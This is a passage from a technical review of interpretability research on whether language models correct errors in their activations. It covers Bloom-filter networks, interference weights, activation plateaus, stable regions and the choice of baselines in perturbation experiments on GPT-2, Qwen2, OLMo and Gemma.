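*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) gives a clearer case of noise removal. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a residual connection. Its input is a sum of the vectors for several tokens, each multiplied by a random positive number. It has to give equal probability to each of those tokens and none to the others, although the vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

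A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item has its own random positions in a row of switches. Storing an item turns on all of its positions, and a lookup reports an item as present if all of its positions are on. The filter never misses a stored item, but it also reports an absent item as present if other items have turned on all of its positions. If half of the switches are on and each item has ten positions, this happens in about one in 1,000 lookups of absent items.

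The trained network works in much the same way. Its input weights fall into two distinct groups, which in effect give each token a set of positions. Before the hidden layer, the values at the switched-on positions vary widely, because tokens differ in strength and some positions belong to several tokens. After the hidden layer, these values lie in a narrow range. In Gibson's proposed construction, the layer does this by subtracting whatever exceeds a fixed level, so that the stream records only which positions are on. The trained weights fit this proposal, because the connections with large positive input weights are exactly those with negative output weights.

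This comes close to error correction as defined earlier. The layer writes a contribution that opposes the unwanted variation, and it preserves the information about which tokens are present. But it removes variation only in the strength of tokens that are present, and false overlaps with absent tokens remain. An absent token with all but one of its positions on still gets a little probability, and one with all of them on gets a full share. The explanation is also incomplete, since it predicts less even probabilities than the network produces.

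Networks may learn to clamp their values only when the size of those values doesn't matter. Gibson's network has to ignore how strong each token is, and the denoising network only has to output zeros and ones. The L⁴ network has to reproduce the size of each positive input, which clamping would destroy. This agrees with the theory that rounding suits binary features but not graded ones. The three networks also differ in other ways, so they can't establish the rule, but the pattern is a reason to expect noise removal in some parts of a language model and not in others.

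### Interference in a tiny language model

A network that leaves interference in place may still work well. Researchers at Anthropic have examined virtual weights to study how much harm interference does. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one feature or token on another, or on an output score, and they calculate it by multiplying the matrices along the path between the two. When many features share a narrow residual stream, training can't set all these effects independently, so some pairs that should be unrelated end up connected. These connections are called interference weights.

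Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so the weights on those connections are the real weights and all others are interference. When they trained a second network from a different random start, its real weights were also clearly positive, but its interference weights were unrelated to the first network's. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so size alone could not distinguish them. Olah and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

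An interference weight can be defined as the difference between the actual weight and the ideal one, or as a weight whose removal does not make the loss worse. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, apply the second definition to a one-layer transformer with only 2.9 million parameters. They split its MLP block into 4,096 candidate features with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the block's output from its input. This gives about 331 million virtual weights, and they can score each one in two ways.

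Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It is an estimate of the difference between the output probabilities with and without the weight,

½ · E[Varₚ(a)],

where a lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all tokens, p is the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over the training text. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the result is 0.125. If its probability is 0.0001, the result is about 0.00005. The same error thus matters 2,500 times less when it falls on an implausible token.

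Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. A negative value means the model predicts better without it.

For example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has is harmful. But it is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model keep "utions" improbable.

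The same pattern holds across the model. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights, but the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups they examined, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

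The evidence mostly suggests that the model tolerates noise rather than removing it. Training strongly pushes the influential weights toward accurate values but does little to fix errors that barely affect the output. The false contribution to "utions" remains in the final scores but is too small to matter beside the others. This would count as correction only if other parts of the model had learned to lower the score for "utions" in response to this particular error, and an implausible token can score low without that. In theory, a one-layer model also has little need for correction.

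Two contributions to one feature in this model do cancel each other. The feature responds to line breaks in computer code, and it receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. Across 271 stretches of text, when one input rose by 1, the other fell by about 0.99 on average, so their sum stayed roughly constant. Turner and colleagues use the case to warn against interpreting either input alone, and there is no evidence that the position signal was an error. Still, a correcting layer in a residual network would have to cancel errors in this way, and ordinary training on text produced such a cancellation.

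## Measuring how far an activation can be moved before the output changes

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check its readings for interference as they can in a toy network. Instead, they push a real activation away from its recorded value and measure how far it can go before later activations or the output change. If the network corrects errors as the theory predicts, the effect should stay close to zero for small pushes, then rise sharply as the pushes get larger.

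### The procedure

1. Choose an early layer and a token, usually the last token of a short prompt.
2. Run the prompt and record the activation at that point.
3. Move the activation a small distance in a chosen direction.
4. Patch the changed activation back in and run the remaining layers.
5. Measure how much the result differs from the clean run.
6. Repeat with larger changes and plot the difference against the size of the change.

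The activation sits on a plateau if the curve stays flat at first and then rises steeply, rather than climbing steadily from the start.

A change made at an early layer passes through more layers before the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tested how this matters in GPT-2 Large by varying the number of layers between where they changed the activation and where they measured the effect. With more layers in between, the plateaus were flatter and their edges sharper. Early layers sharpened the edges more than the same number of late layers did.

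Changing the activation at the last token is convenient because the model predicts the next token from that position, and the activations at earlier tokens stay the same. But every later attention block can still read those earlier activations, so some of the tolerance may come from attention retrieving the information again rather than from the model removing the error.

### Moving the activation

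Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, moved activations in two ways. One was to add a vector, giving a + αd, where a is the activation, d the direction and α the step size. This resembles interference and steering, but it usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction, and with normalisation the effect of a step depends on that length.

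The other way rotates the activation and keeps its length fixed:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, and θ is the angle of rotation. At 40 degrees, the activation keeps 77% of its original component and lies 0.68 of its own length away from where it started. Rotation separates the effect of direction from that of length, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use it by default.

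The experimenter also has to choose a direction in which to move the activation. A random direction imitates noise unrelated to any particular feature, but the result depends heavily on how the experimenter samples it. The alternative is to move from the original activation A towards B, the activation from another prompt, along A + α(B − A) with α running from 0 to 1. Both ends of this path are real activations, so the experimenter knows how the model behaves at each end and can look for the point where the behaviour changes from one to the other.

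### Measuring the change

KL divergence compares the clean probabilities P for the next token with the perturbed probabilities Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t)),

summed over all tokens t. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If a model gives two tokens 73% and 27% and the perturbation swaps them, it is 0.46. In some tests Heimersheim and Mendel put the end of the plateau at 0.5. KL divergence has the advantage of measuring what the model would actually do differently.

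L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, can pick up changes in a late layer that don't affect the prediction, but its scale varies a lot between prompts. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, avoids some of this variation by ignoring length, but it also misses any change that only lengthens or shortens the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure at the second-to-last layer because the last layer is known to behave atypically.

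For interpolation, a relative distance makes different prompt pairs comparable. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, define

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

and plot d(α)/d(1), where F stands for all the layers after the patch. Shinkle and Heimersheim instead divide the distance from the A result by the sum of the distances from both results:

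‖x − x_A‖ / (‖x − x_A‖ + ‖x − x_B‖),

where x is the result for the interpolated activation and x_A and x_B are the results at the two ends. Both measures run from 0 at A to 1 at B.

### Real and random starting points in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They took 10-token stretches of web text, perturbed the last token's activation after the first layer, and measured the effect on the logits or at the end of the last layer. They compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

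Rotating real activations in random directions barely changed the KL divergence until about 40 degrees. Rotating from the artificial starting points increased it immediately. The same contrast appeared when vectors were added instead of rotated, and when late-layer activations were measured instead of KL divergence. Therefore, not every point in activation space has a flat range around it.

This fits the theory, in which thresholds remove the small false readings that a random push adds to inactive features. An artificial activation may leave many features half on, close to their thresholds, where any push has an effect. But Heimersheim also suggests that the result may just show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The experiment was short and exploratory, reported mostly as example curves for single prompts, so 40 degrees is a rough figure for one small model.

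If plateaus come from correcting individual features, an activation assembled from the right features should also have a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested this with activations built from sparse autoencoder directions and found no plateaus like those around real activations. This counts against the simple version of the theory, unless the autoencoder's directions don't match the model's real features or the synthetic activations combine features that never occur together.

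### From one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues studied the region between two real activations in newer models. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2 and two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They interpolated in 50 steps between activations after the first layer and measured the L2 distance after the last layer.

The first experiments used hand-picked pairs of prompts that differ only in their last word. Qwen2-0.5B continues "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet", and the version ending in "was in" with "a". As the activation moved from one prompt's value to the other's, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted words followed much the same curve. When the two prompts were similar, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud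 of dust", the relative distance rose in almost a straight line.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts lie in the same stable region and dissimilar prompts in different ones. The straight line for similar prompts is consistent with an output that hardly changes, because relative distance always ends at 1, however small the total change is. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models distinguish even similar prompts more precisely.

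They then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books and computed the steepest slope of each relative-distance curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 throughout. At a slope of 10, the output is changing fast enough to cover the whole distance in a tenth of the path.

In randomly initialised OLMo models, the curves were close to straight. They grew steeper during training, and stopped steepening earlier in the smaller model than in the larger one. The plateaus therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. Coloured maps of a plane through three activations in OLMo-7B show the same development, from a smooth gradient to solid patches whose borders become sharper.

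Larger models also had steeper curves. Depth may explain some of this, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B only 16, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that more layers make plateaus sharper. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, so comparing those two is a fairer test of size.

The link between regions and meaning is weaker than the hand-picked examples suggest. Among the random pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, those whose steepest slope was below 1.2 always ended in the same token, and those whose steepest slope was above 10 ended in different tokens. One of the flattest pairs was "chambers for ages," and "to Tarzan's consternation,", which both end in a comma but have little else in common. After a single layer, the activation probably still reflects mainly its own token, so the regions at this depth may separate prompts more by their last token than by their overall meaning.

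For unrelated pairs, the far end of the curve (α = 1) also reflects a combination of activations that no ordinary input would produce. The patched run keeps prompt A's context throughout, so the model processes B's activation among A's earlier tokens.

### One boundary, many switching neurons

A network of ReLU neurons divides its input space into polytopes, regions with flat sides. The same neurons are on throughout each polytope, so the network acts there as a single linear map plus a constant. If a stable region were one polytope, the ordinary behaviour of ReLUs would be enough to explain plateaus.

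Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B. The model's MLP blocks contain gates, neurons that control how much of a signal passes, and the sign of a gate is roughly equivalent to a ReLU being on or off. Moving an activation from one prompt's value to another's typically changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates, but usually crossed only one boundary between stable regions. A stable region therefore covers many polytopes.

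A gate changes the output only slightly at the moment it passes through zero, so many of the counted switches could be almost irrelevant. Still, the network's linear map changes repeatedly along the path while the output stays nearly the same, and the output then changes quickly within a short stretch.

The switches are also unevenly spread. Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large switched per unit of distance moved. In most layers, this density rose moderately where the plateau ended, but there was no such rise for a prompt pair without a plateau. Polytope boundaries are therefore closer together at the boundary between stable regions.

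### How the measurement can mislead

Straight-line interpolation can give the activation a length that real activations rarely have. Halfway between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the interpolated vector is only 71% as long as either. After normalisation, its direction changes twice as fast in the middle of the path as at the ends. This alone would produce a maximum slope of about 1.3, which looks like a faint boundary, but some of the Qwen2 pairs have slopes above 10. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoid the problem by interpolating the direction along an arc and the length separately.

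Because the softmax saturates, the probabilities can plateau even when the activations do not. Suppose the lead of "yes" over "no" falls in a straight line from 8 logits to −8. The probability of "yes" stays close to 1, drops quickly and then stays close to 0. At its steepest, it falls about four times as fast as its average rate. KL divergence is also insensitive to logit changes when the model is already confident. It is only 0.0015 when the lead falls from 8 to 6, but 0.46 when the lead falls by the same amount from 1 to −1. Measuring the activations in a late layer avoids both problems.

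Shinkle and Heimersheim's formula for relative distance also doesn't show whether a result lies between the two ends or far from both, because any result equally far from the ends scores 0.5. A path may also pass through a third kind of output, which a curve of distances from the two ends would not reveal. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and asked for the most common colour. Part of the way along, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green", which they answered at neither end.

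Relative distance also can't show whether the network has shrunk the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation of length 10 leads to a difference of 20 in the last layer, while replacing A with B leads to a difference of 400. The relative distance is 0.05 and the curve looks flat, although the perturbation has doubled. The workshop paper *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), by the same group as the stable-regions study, suggests that the regions may contribute to error correction. Testing this requires tracking the difference itself from layer to layer.

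Medians hide variation between prompts. If 70% of pairs jump from 0 to 1 exactly halfway and the other 30% follow a straight line, the median curve is a perfect step even though the straight-line pairs have no plateau. Janiak and colleagues report quartiles for the steepest slopes, which show some of the spread. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use medians over 30 prompts and leave out uncertainty bands because the size of the response varies so much between prompts.

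### The Gemma exception

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. They reported that Google's Gemma was a notable exception but did not explain why. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and used it as their main model.

The place of measurement may explain the difference. Janiak and colleagues measure the activation after the last layer, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim deliberately avoid measuring there. If Gemma's last layer changes the stream strongly, it could obscure a plateau that is visible one layer earlier. But the main result of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a comparison between single directions and their mixtures, also held when they measured KL divergence on the logits, which come after the last layer, so that layer doesn't remove everything they found.

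With their method, a plateau-breaking angle can also exist without a plateau. For each pair of directions, they find the largest median response along each one and set the threshold at half the smaller value. Any curve that rises from zero to its maximum must cross that threshold, even a straight line, so their comparison could work in a model whose plateaus are weak. They set a separate threshold for each pair because sensitivity differed up to 70-fold between directions when they measured KL divergence, which made a single threshold too high for some directions and too low for others.

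Marro and colleagues provide a partial check. They interpolated in 40 steps between pairs of questions, such as whether apples can be eaten raw and whether bananas can, and divided the steepest change in the model's answer by its total range. This ratio averaged 5.1 for Gemma 1, 5.4 for Gemma 2 and 5.0 for Llama 3, so Gemma was similar to Llama 3, which belongs to a family in which Janiak and colleagues had found stable regions. Phi-3 and Llama 2 reached about 9. These slopes are weak evidence about activations, because converting outputs to probabilities can by itself produce a slope of 4. Half of the pairs were also meant to have the same answer at both ends, where the total range may be tiny and the ratio mostly noise.

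The most likely explanation is that the two groups measured different things, and that Gemma has plateaus that are less pronounced or less visible after the last layer. Nobody has shown this directly, but running both procedures on the same Gemma model would mostly settle the question.

### Plateaus without superposition

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory by Hänni and colleagues, objected that the GPT-2 results would follow even if the model did not use superposition. He assumes only that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and reads information along particular directions.

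A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly should give the same answer whichever worked examples precede the question. Those examples change the activation slightly, so the output has to stay stable around real activations. Training does not require the same stability around activations that never occur. Random pushes also do little because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model reads. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, a random push of length 10 typically changes the activation's component along any one such direction by only about 0.36.

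Heimersheim accepted that the experiments can't tell whether a model uses superposition. He had assumed that it does and wanted to test for error correction. But he replied that correct behaviour is a reason to expect insensitivity and doesn't explain how the model achieves it. He considered three mechanisms:

- The perturbation changes the logits, but the best token's lead is too large for the answer to change. Heimersheim doubted that KL divergence would then behave as it did. For very confident predictions it could, but a few words of random web text seldom allow such confidence.
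- The final normalisation or the conversion to probabilities hides the change. When he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, the difference between random directions and directions towards other real activations disappeared, so the conversion to outputs was not producing that difference.
- A perturbation in an early layer causes a smaller change in later layers if the starting activation is a real one. The late-layer distances pointed to this, and he thought it still required some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind that superposition calls for.

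Chan's objection shows that plateaus alone do not establish superposition. It also explains why the plateaus sharpen during training, since a better model has more correct behaviour that a small change could disrupt. It is less clear that the objection explains how wide the plateaus are. Correct behaviour requires stability only as far as natural variation moves an activation, and neither Chan nor Heimersheim reported measuring whether that distance is close to 40 degrees.

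His reply also has a gap. A perturbation can cause a smaller change from a real activation than from a random starting point even if later layers don't shrink it. Those layers might amplify perturbations of artificial activations and leave the size of perturbations of real ones unchanged.

Later work has suggested mechanisms that don't depend on superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention that real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and that later layers may move slightly displaced activations back onto it. This would still be error correction, but it would restore typical activations instead of removing noise from individual features.

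*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali et al., 2026) studies a few entries in a network's activations that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its weighted input plus its bias equals zero. If one entry is 1,000 and its weight is 0.05, it contributes 50 to that sum, and small changes in other entries can't switch the neuron. Massive entries therefore keep an activation far from the boundaries of its polytope, where neurons switch.

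In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59% of predictions survived an attack designed to change them. When Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest entries to zero, only 2% survived, compared with 57% when they removed four random entries. Zeroing the largest entries also reduced accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the lost robustness may come from general damage to the model.

This mechanism explains tolerance of very small changes better than it explains plateaus. A neuron that doesn't switch still passes a perturbation on, so the response is linear, not flat, and the plateaus in Qwen2 extend across hundreds of switching gates. Massive activations also tend to occur at the first token of a text, or at full stops and line breaks. The plateau experiments perturb the last token, which would usually have a massive activation only if the prompt ended in a full stop or line break.

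## Choosing the directions and the baselines to compare

According to the theory, a network that removes interference should react more strongly to perturbations along feature directions than along other directions. Testing this requires a baseline of equally large perturbations that represent ordinary noise. In 2024, researchers ran a series of such tests, mostly on GPT-2 small. When they switched to a more realistic baseline, two apparent effects shrank or disappeared.

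### Reconstruction errors that looked unusually harmful

A sparse autoencoder reproduces an activation only approximately. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether this error changes a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size. He replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with their reconstructions, one layer at a time, over 2 million tokens of text. For comparison, he replaced the same activations with random points at the same distance from the original, with every direction equally likely (isotropic noise). The KL divergence from the original predictions was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points.

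Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. It wasn't caused by reconstructions tending to be too short, because giving the original activation the reconstruction's length changed almost nothing. It also didn't depend on errors at many tokens reinforcing one another, because when he replaced the activation at only one token in each passage, the KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high as for random points. At many tokens, though, the reconstruction did about as much damage as a random point, while at others it did far more.

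He also suspected the baseline. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions and mostly ignores 500 of them. An isotropic perturbation then puts half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. For small perturbations, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so an error that lies entirely in the 500 dimensions the model uses would produce about twice the KL divergence of an isotropic perturbation of the same length, without being otherwise unusual. By the same reasoning, a 4.5-fold gap would require the model to ignore about 78% of its dimensions.

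### Why isotropic noise has so little effect

Activations vary much more along some directions than others. For example, a network's activations might have two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Later layers might use only the first entry, because the second hardly changes from one input to the next.

An isotropic perturbation of length 5 has a squared length of 25, of which the first entry contributes 12.5 on average. The difference between two ordinary activations, (12, 3) and (−4, 2), is (16, 1). Scaled to length 5, it becomes (4.99, 0.31), and the first entry contributes 24.9. The network reacts about twice as strongly to the scaled difference as to the isotropic perturbation, although both have the same length and neither is a feature.

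The gap can be much larger with more dimensions. If 10 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance, an isotropic vector would have, on average, only 1.3% of its squared length in those 10, compared with nearly 90% for a typical difference between two activations.

Mean and covariance matching gives random vectors the same unequal variances as real activations. The experimenter records many activations and computes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each entry and how the entries vary together. Each random activation is then

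x = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ

and z is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. In the example, L multiplies the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so z = (0.6, −1.2) becomes (6, −1.2), plus the mean.

Activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same variance as real activations lose the sparsity that the theory of error correction depends on. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.99, so the matched normal distribution gives it values of around 1 in size on most inputs, about half of them negative, and almost never 10.

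### Ablating a feature and doubling it

Lindsey (2024), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, studied SAE features instead of SAE errors. The autoencoder was trained on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, Lindsey took passages where it was active, set the feature's strength to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's loss rose. The controls included random perturbations of the same size.

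Lindsey found that the features affected the output more than expected by chance, which suggested that they were effective "levers". But Lindsey called isotropic noise arguably a weak baseline, for much the same reason Gurnee gave. An autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, so its directions probably concentrate in the dimensions that matter most, whether or not the model uses each one as a feature.

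Ablating a feature also did much more damage than doubling it. If the feature has strength 4, ablation subtracts 4 and doubling adds 4, so both move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions. A threshold that saturates could produce this asymmetry, because a feature that is already fully on can't be turned on any further. A simpler explanation is that ablation deletes information the model needs for the current passage, while doubling leaves it in place. Either way, removing part of the original activation can do more harm than adding something of equal size.

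### Directions towards other activations

Heimersheim and Mendel matched their random directions to the mean and covariance of real activations from the start, because the model had turned out to be much less sensitive to isotropic directions. Besides testing for plateaus, they compared two kinds of direction from the same real activation, one towards the activation from an unrelated text and the other towards a matched random point. In every example they examined, the KL divergence rose sooner in the direction of the unrelated text's activation.

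They had expected this because the difference between two real activations should consist of a few hundred features, about half with a negative sign, while a random direction should slightly change perhaps 20,000 features.

The experiment's weakness was that each direction d ran from the original activation to a target. Halfway along, everything in the original activation had only half its strength, so the experiment partly ablated the original while adding something new.

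Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, separated these two effects by comparing five kinds of direction:

| Direction | How to construct it | Has realistic variances | Subtracts the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Choose any direction with equal probability | No | No |
| Matched random difference | Subtract the original from a matched random point | Yes | Yes |
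| Matched random mixture | Subtract one matched random point from another | Yes | No |
| Real difference | Subtract the original from another real activation | Yes | Yes |
| Real mixture | Subtract one unrelated real activation from another | Yes | No |

They perturbed the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every token position, using perturbations of length 0 to 101, and averaged the KL divergence, again over about 2 million tokens. Two real activations at this layer are 81.6 apart on average, so a step of about 41 from one towards another typically produces an equal mix of the two.

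Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than those that didn't, for both real and random activations. Matched random mixtures had more effect than isotropic directions, which confirms that unequal variances matter. Directions towards real activations again had more effect than directions towards matched random ones, but the two kinds of mixture hardly differed. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report that he was less confident in its result, which the choice of baseline might largely explain.

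This explanation is incomplete. Both directions in the original comparison subtracted the same activation, so the subtraction alone can't explain why one had more effect. What replaces the original must also matter. A path towards a real activation may enter a different stable region sooner than a path towards a random point.

Heimersheim and Mendel had also found the difference when they rotated the activation at constant length. A rotation uses only the part of d perpendicular to the original, and subtracting the original from the target doesn't change that part. Rotations by the same angle also weaken the original equally. Lee and Heimersheim tested only straight steps, so their criticism doesn't directly explain the rotation result. But that result comes from a small number of example prompts, so it should be tested on more.

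The lack of a difference between the mixtures is also weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because we can learn little from the comparison about how a model would react to a single feature. If a real mixture contains 200 features in equal amounts and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the step changes each feature by only about 7% of its length, and a threshold could remove changes this small.

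### What happened to the SAE results

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's test with the new baselines. They confirmed that reconstructions change the output much more than isotropic noise of the same size. But both kinds of mixture generally produced a KL divergence close to that of the reconstruction. At layer 6, the mixtures and reconstructions had nearly equal divergences for autoencoders with many levels of sparsity. The match was worse at some other layers, and nobody has explained why. Still, most of what had looked pathological came from comparing the errors with directions the model barely uses.

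The results for SAE features changed too. Directions from all the autoencoders had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some autoencoders gave directions with more effect than matched random mixtures. The features had more effect when the autoencoder used fewer of them at a time. Sparser autoencoders may find directions closer to the model's own features, but Lee and Heimersheim point out that these directions may simply align better with those in which activations vary most. If so, even the matched baseline is not strict enough for a single direction, because it matches the variances only on average.

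Features from end-to-end autoencoders did not have more effect than those from ordinary autoencoders, even though end-to-end training rewards reconstructions that preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that at least one version of this training exploits directions outside the usual activation space, where the autoencoder can make large errors that hardly affect the model. The error curves fit this explanation, since they stay low up to a length of about 50 and then rise steeply.

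However, a direction's variance doesn't always match its importance. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, argue that ordinary autoencoders tend to neglect features that have small activation values but strongly influence the output. A covariance-matched baseline would rarely point towards such features. Matching can also hide a real effect. If the model's features create most of the variance, the matched random directions already point partly towards them, so the remaining difference understates how much those features differ from other directions.

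### Building activations from SAE features

Giglemiani and colleagues, whose synthetic activations lacked the plateaus of real ones, tried several recipes in GPT-2 small. Each began with the features active in a real activation, replaced them with others and kept the original strengths:

- In the random recipe, the replacements could be any features.
- In the frequency-matched recipe, each replacement came from the ten features that are active about as often as the original one.
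- In the structured recipe, the strongest feature's replacement was active about as often and had a cosine similarity of about 0.42 with it, the average between two real activations. The other replacements overlapped with the new strongest feature as much as the original features had overlapped with the old one.

They moved real activations towards 1,000 targets of each kind, in 100 steps of length 0.5, and found where the activation after the last layer changed fastest. To compare a recipe with real targets, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

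Targets can lie at different distances, so Giglemiani and colleagues also repeated the experiment with steps equal to 1% of the distance to each target. Their results were:

| Target | Average length at the fastest change | KS, fixed steps | KS, relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched random point | 26.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random features | 25.7 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
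| Frequency-matched features | 24.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Structured features | 21.7 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With fixed steps, the structured recipe came by far the closest to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents" and that the relations between its features matter. But much of the structured recipe's advantage came from its targets being closer to the starting point than the frequency-matched ones. They were closer partly because the recipe set the similarity between the strongest features. With relative steps, even randomly chosen features came slightly closer to real activations than the structured recipe did. This contradicts the paper's description, which ranks the random recipe last in that test.

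Matched random points remained the least realistic targets in both versions, which suggests that SAE features capture something about activations beyond their mean and covariance. All these directions were still computed by subtracting the original activation, so they share the problem of the earlier experiment.

The plateau test gave a different ranking. Giglemiani and colleagues started from real, synthetic and matched random activations, moved each towards a random point and recorded when the late-layer distance passed 20. The distance stayed below 20 longest for real activations. Structured activations did about as well as random points, and frequency-matched ones did worse. A synthetic activation used as a target can therefore affect the model almost as a real one does, yet have no plateau around it. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of the gap.

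A fixed cutoff of 20 doesn't measure the width of a plateau directly, because the curves climbed in a straight line, with different slopes, before their sharp rise. An activation with a steep initial slope could reach 20 early even if its sharp rise came no sooner. The results show that the model is more sensitive around synthetic activations, but they don't rule out a threshold there.

Later work on larger models also found little special about SAE directions. *Finding features in transformers* compares them with differences between unrelated real activations in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and in most cases the two had similar effects. A direction from English to Mandarin, computed from the average activations of matched prompts, broke the plateau at much smaller angles. The perturbed prompts were in English, so this direction also subtracted whatever marked them as English. A random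 difference doesn't systematically remove a property of the prompt, which may explain part of the gap.

### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Give the perturbations the same length, and control how they change the length of the activation itself. Rotation does both. With straight steps towards a target, report both the absolute distance and the fraction of the way to the target, since the ranking can depend on which one the experimenter uses.

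2. Match the mean and covariance of real activations from the same layer and token position. This takes many samples. GPT-2 small's covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and Giglemiani and colleagues estimated it from 32,000 activations. With fewer than 768, the matched vectors would have no variation at all along some directions.

3. Subtract the original activation in every condition or in none. Check also whether a candidate direction removes a feature that is present in the prompt, since removing a feature can do more damage than strengthening it.

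4. Include differences between real activations that share no concept. They keep the clustering and sparsity that a normal distribution loses. If the candidate direction is an average over many pairs of prompts, average the same number of unrelated pairs for the baseline, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later did with 30 pairs in what they call their most stringent non-feature baseline.

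## Testing whether feature directions are treated differently from their mixtures

The GPT-2 experiments compared candidate feature directions with various kinds of noise, and the results depended on which kind was used. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test that depends less on this choice. They measured how far they could push an activation along each of two candidate feature directions and along mixtures of the two.

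If a network has a separate threshold for each feature, it should tolerate a longer push when the push is divided between two features. Suppose a network reacts as soon as its reading for feature A or feature B rises by 1. A push along A has to be only 1 long, but a push in the direction halfway between A and B has to be 1.41 long, because it raises each reading by only 0.71 per unit of length. A network that reacts only to the overall length of a push would react at length 1 in both cases.

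### The response model

To place real networks between these two cases, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a perturbation δ as

R(δ) = F(w₁|f₁·δ|^p + w₂|f₂·δ|^p + …),

where each f is a feature direction of length 1, each w is the network's sensitivity to that feature, and F turns the sum into the size of the downstream change. The exponent p determines how much more a concentrated push counts than a divided one. With equal weights, a push of length 1 along one feature makes the sum 1. Dividing the same push equally between two features also gives 1 at p = 2, but only 0.71 at p = 3 and 0.5 at p = 4.

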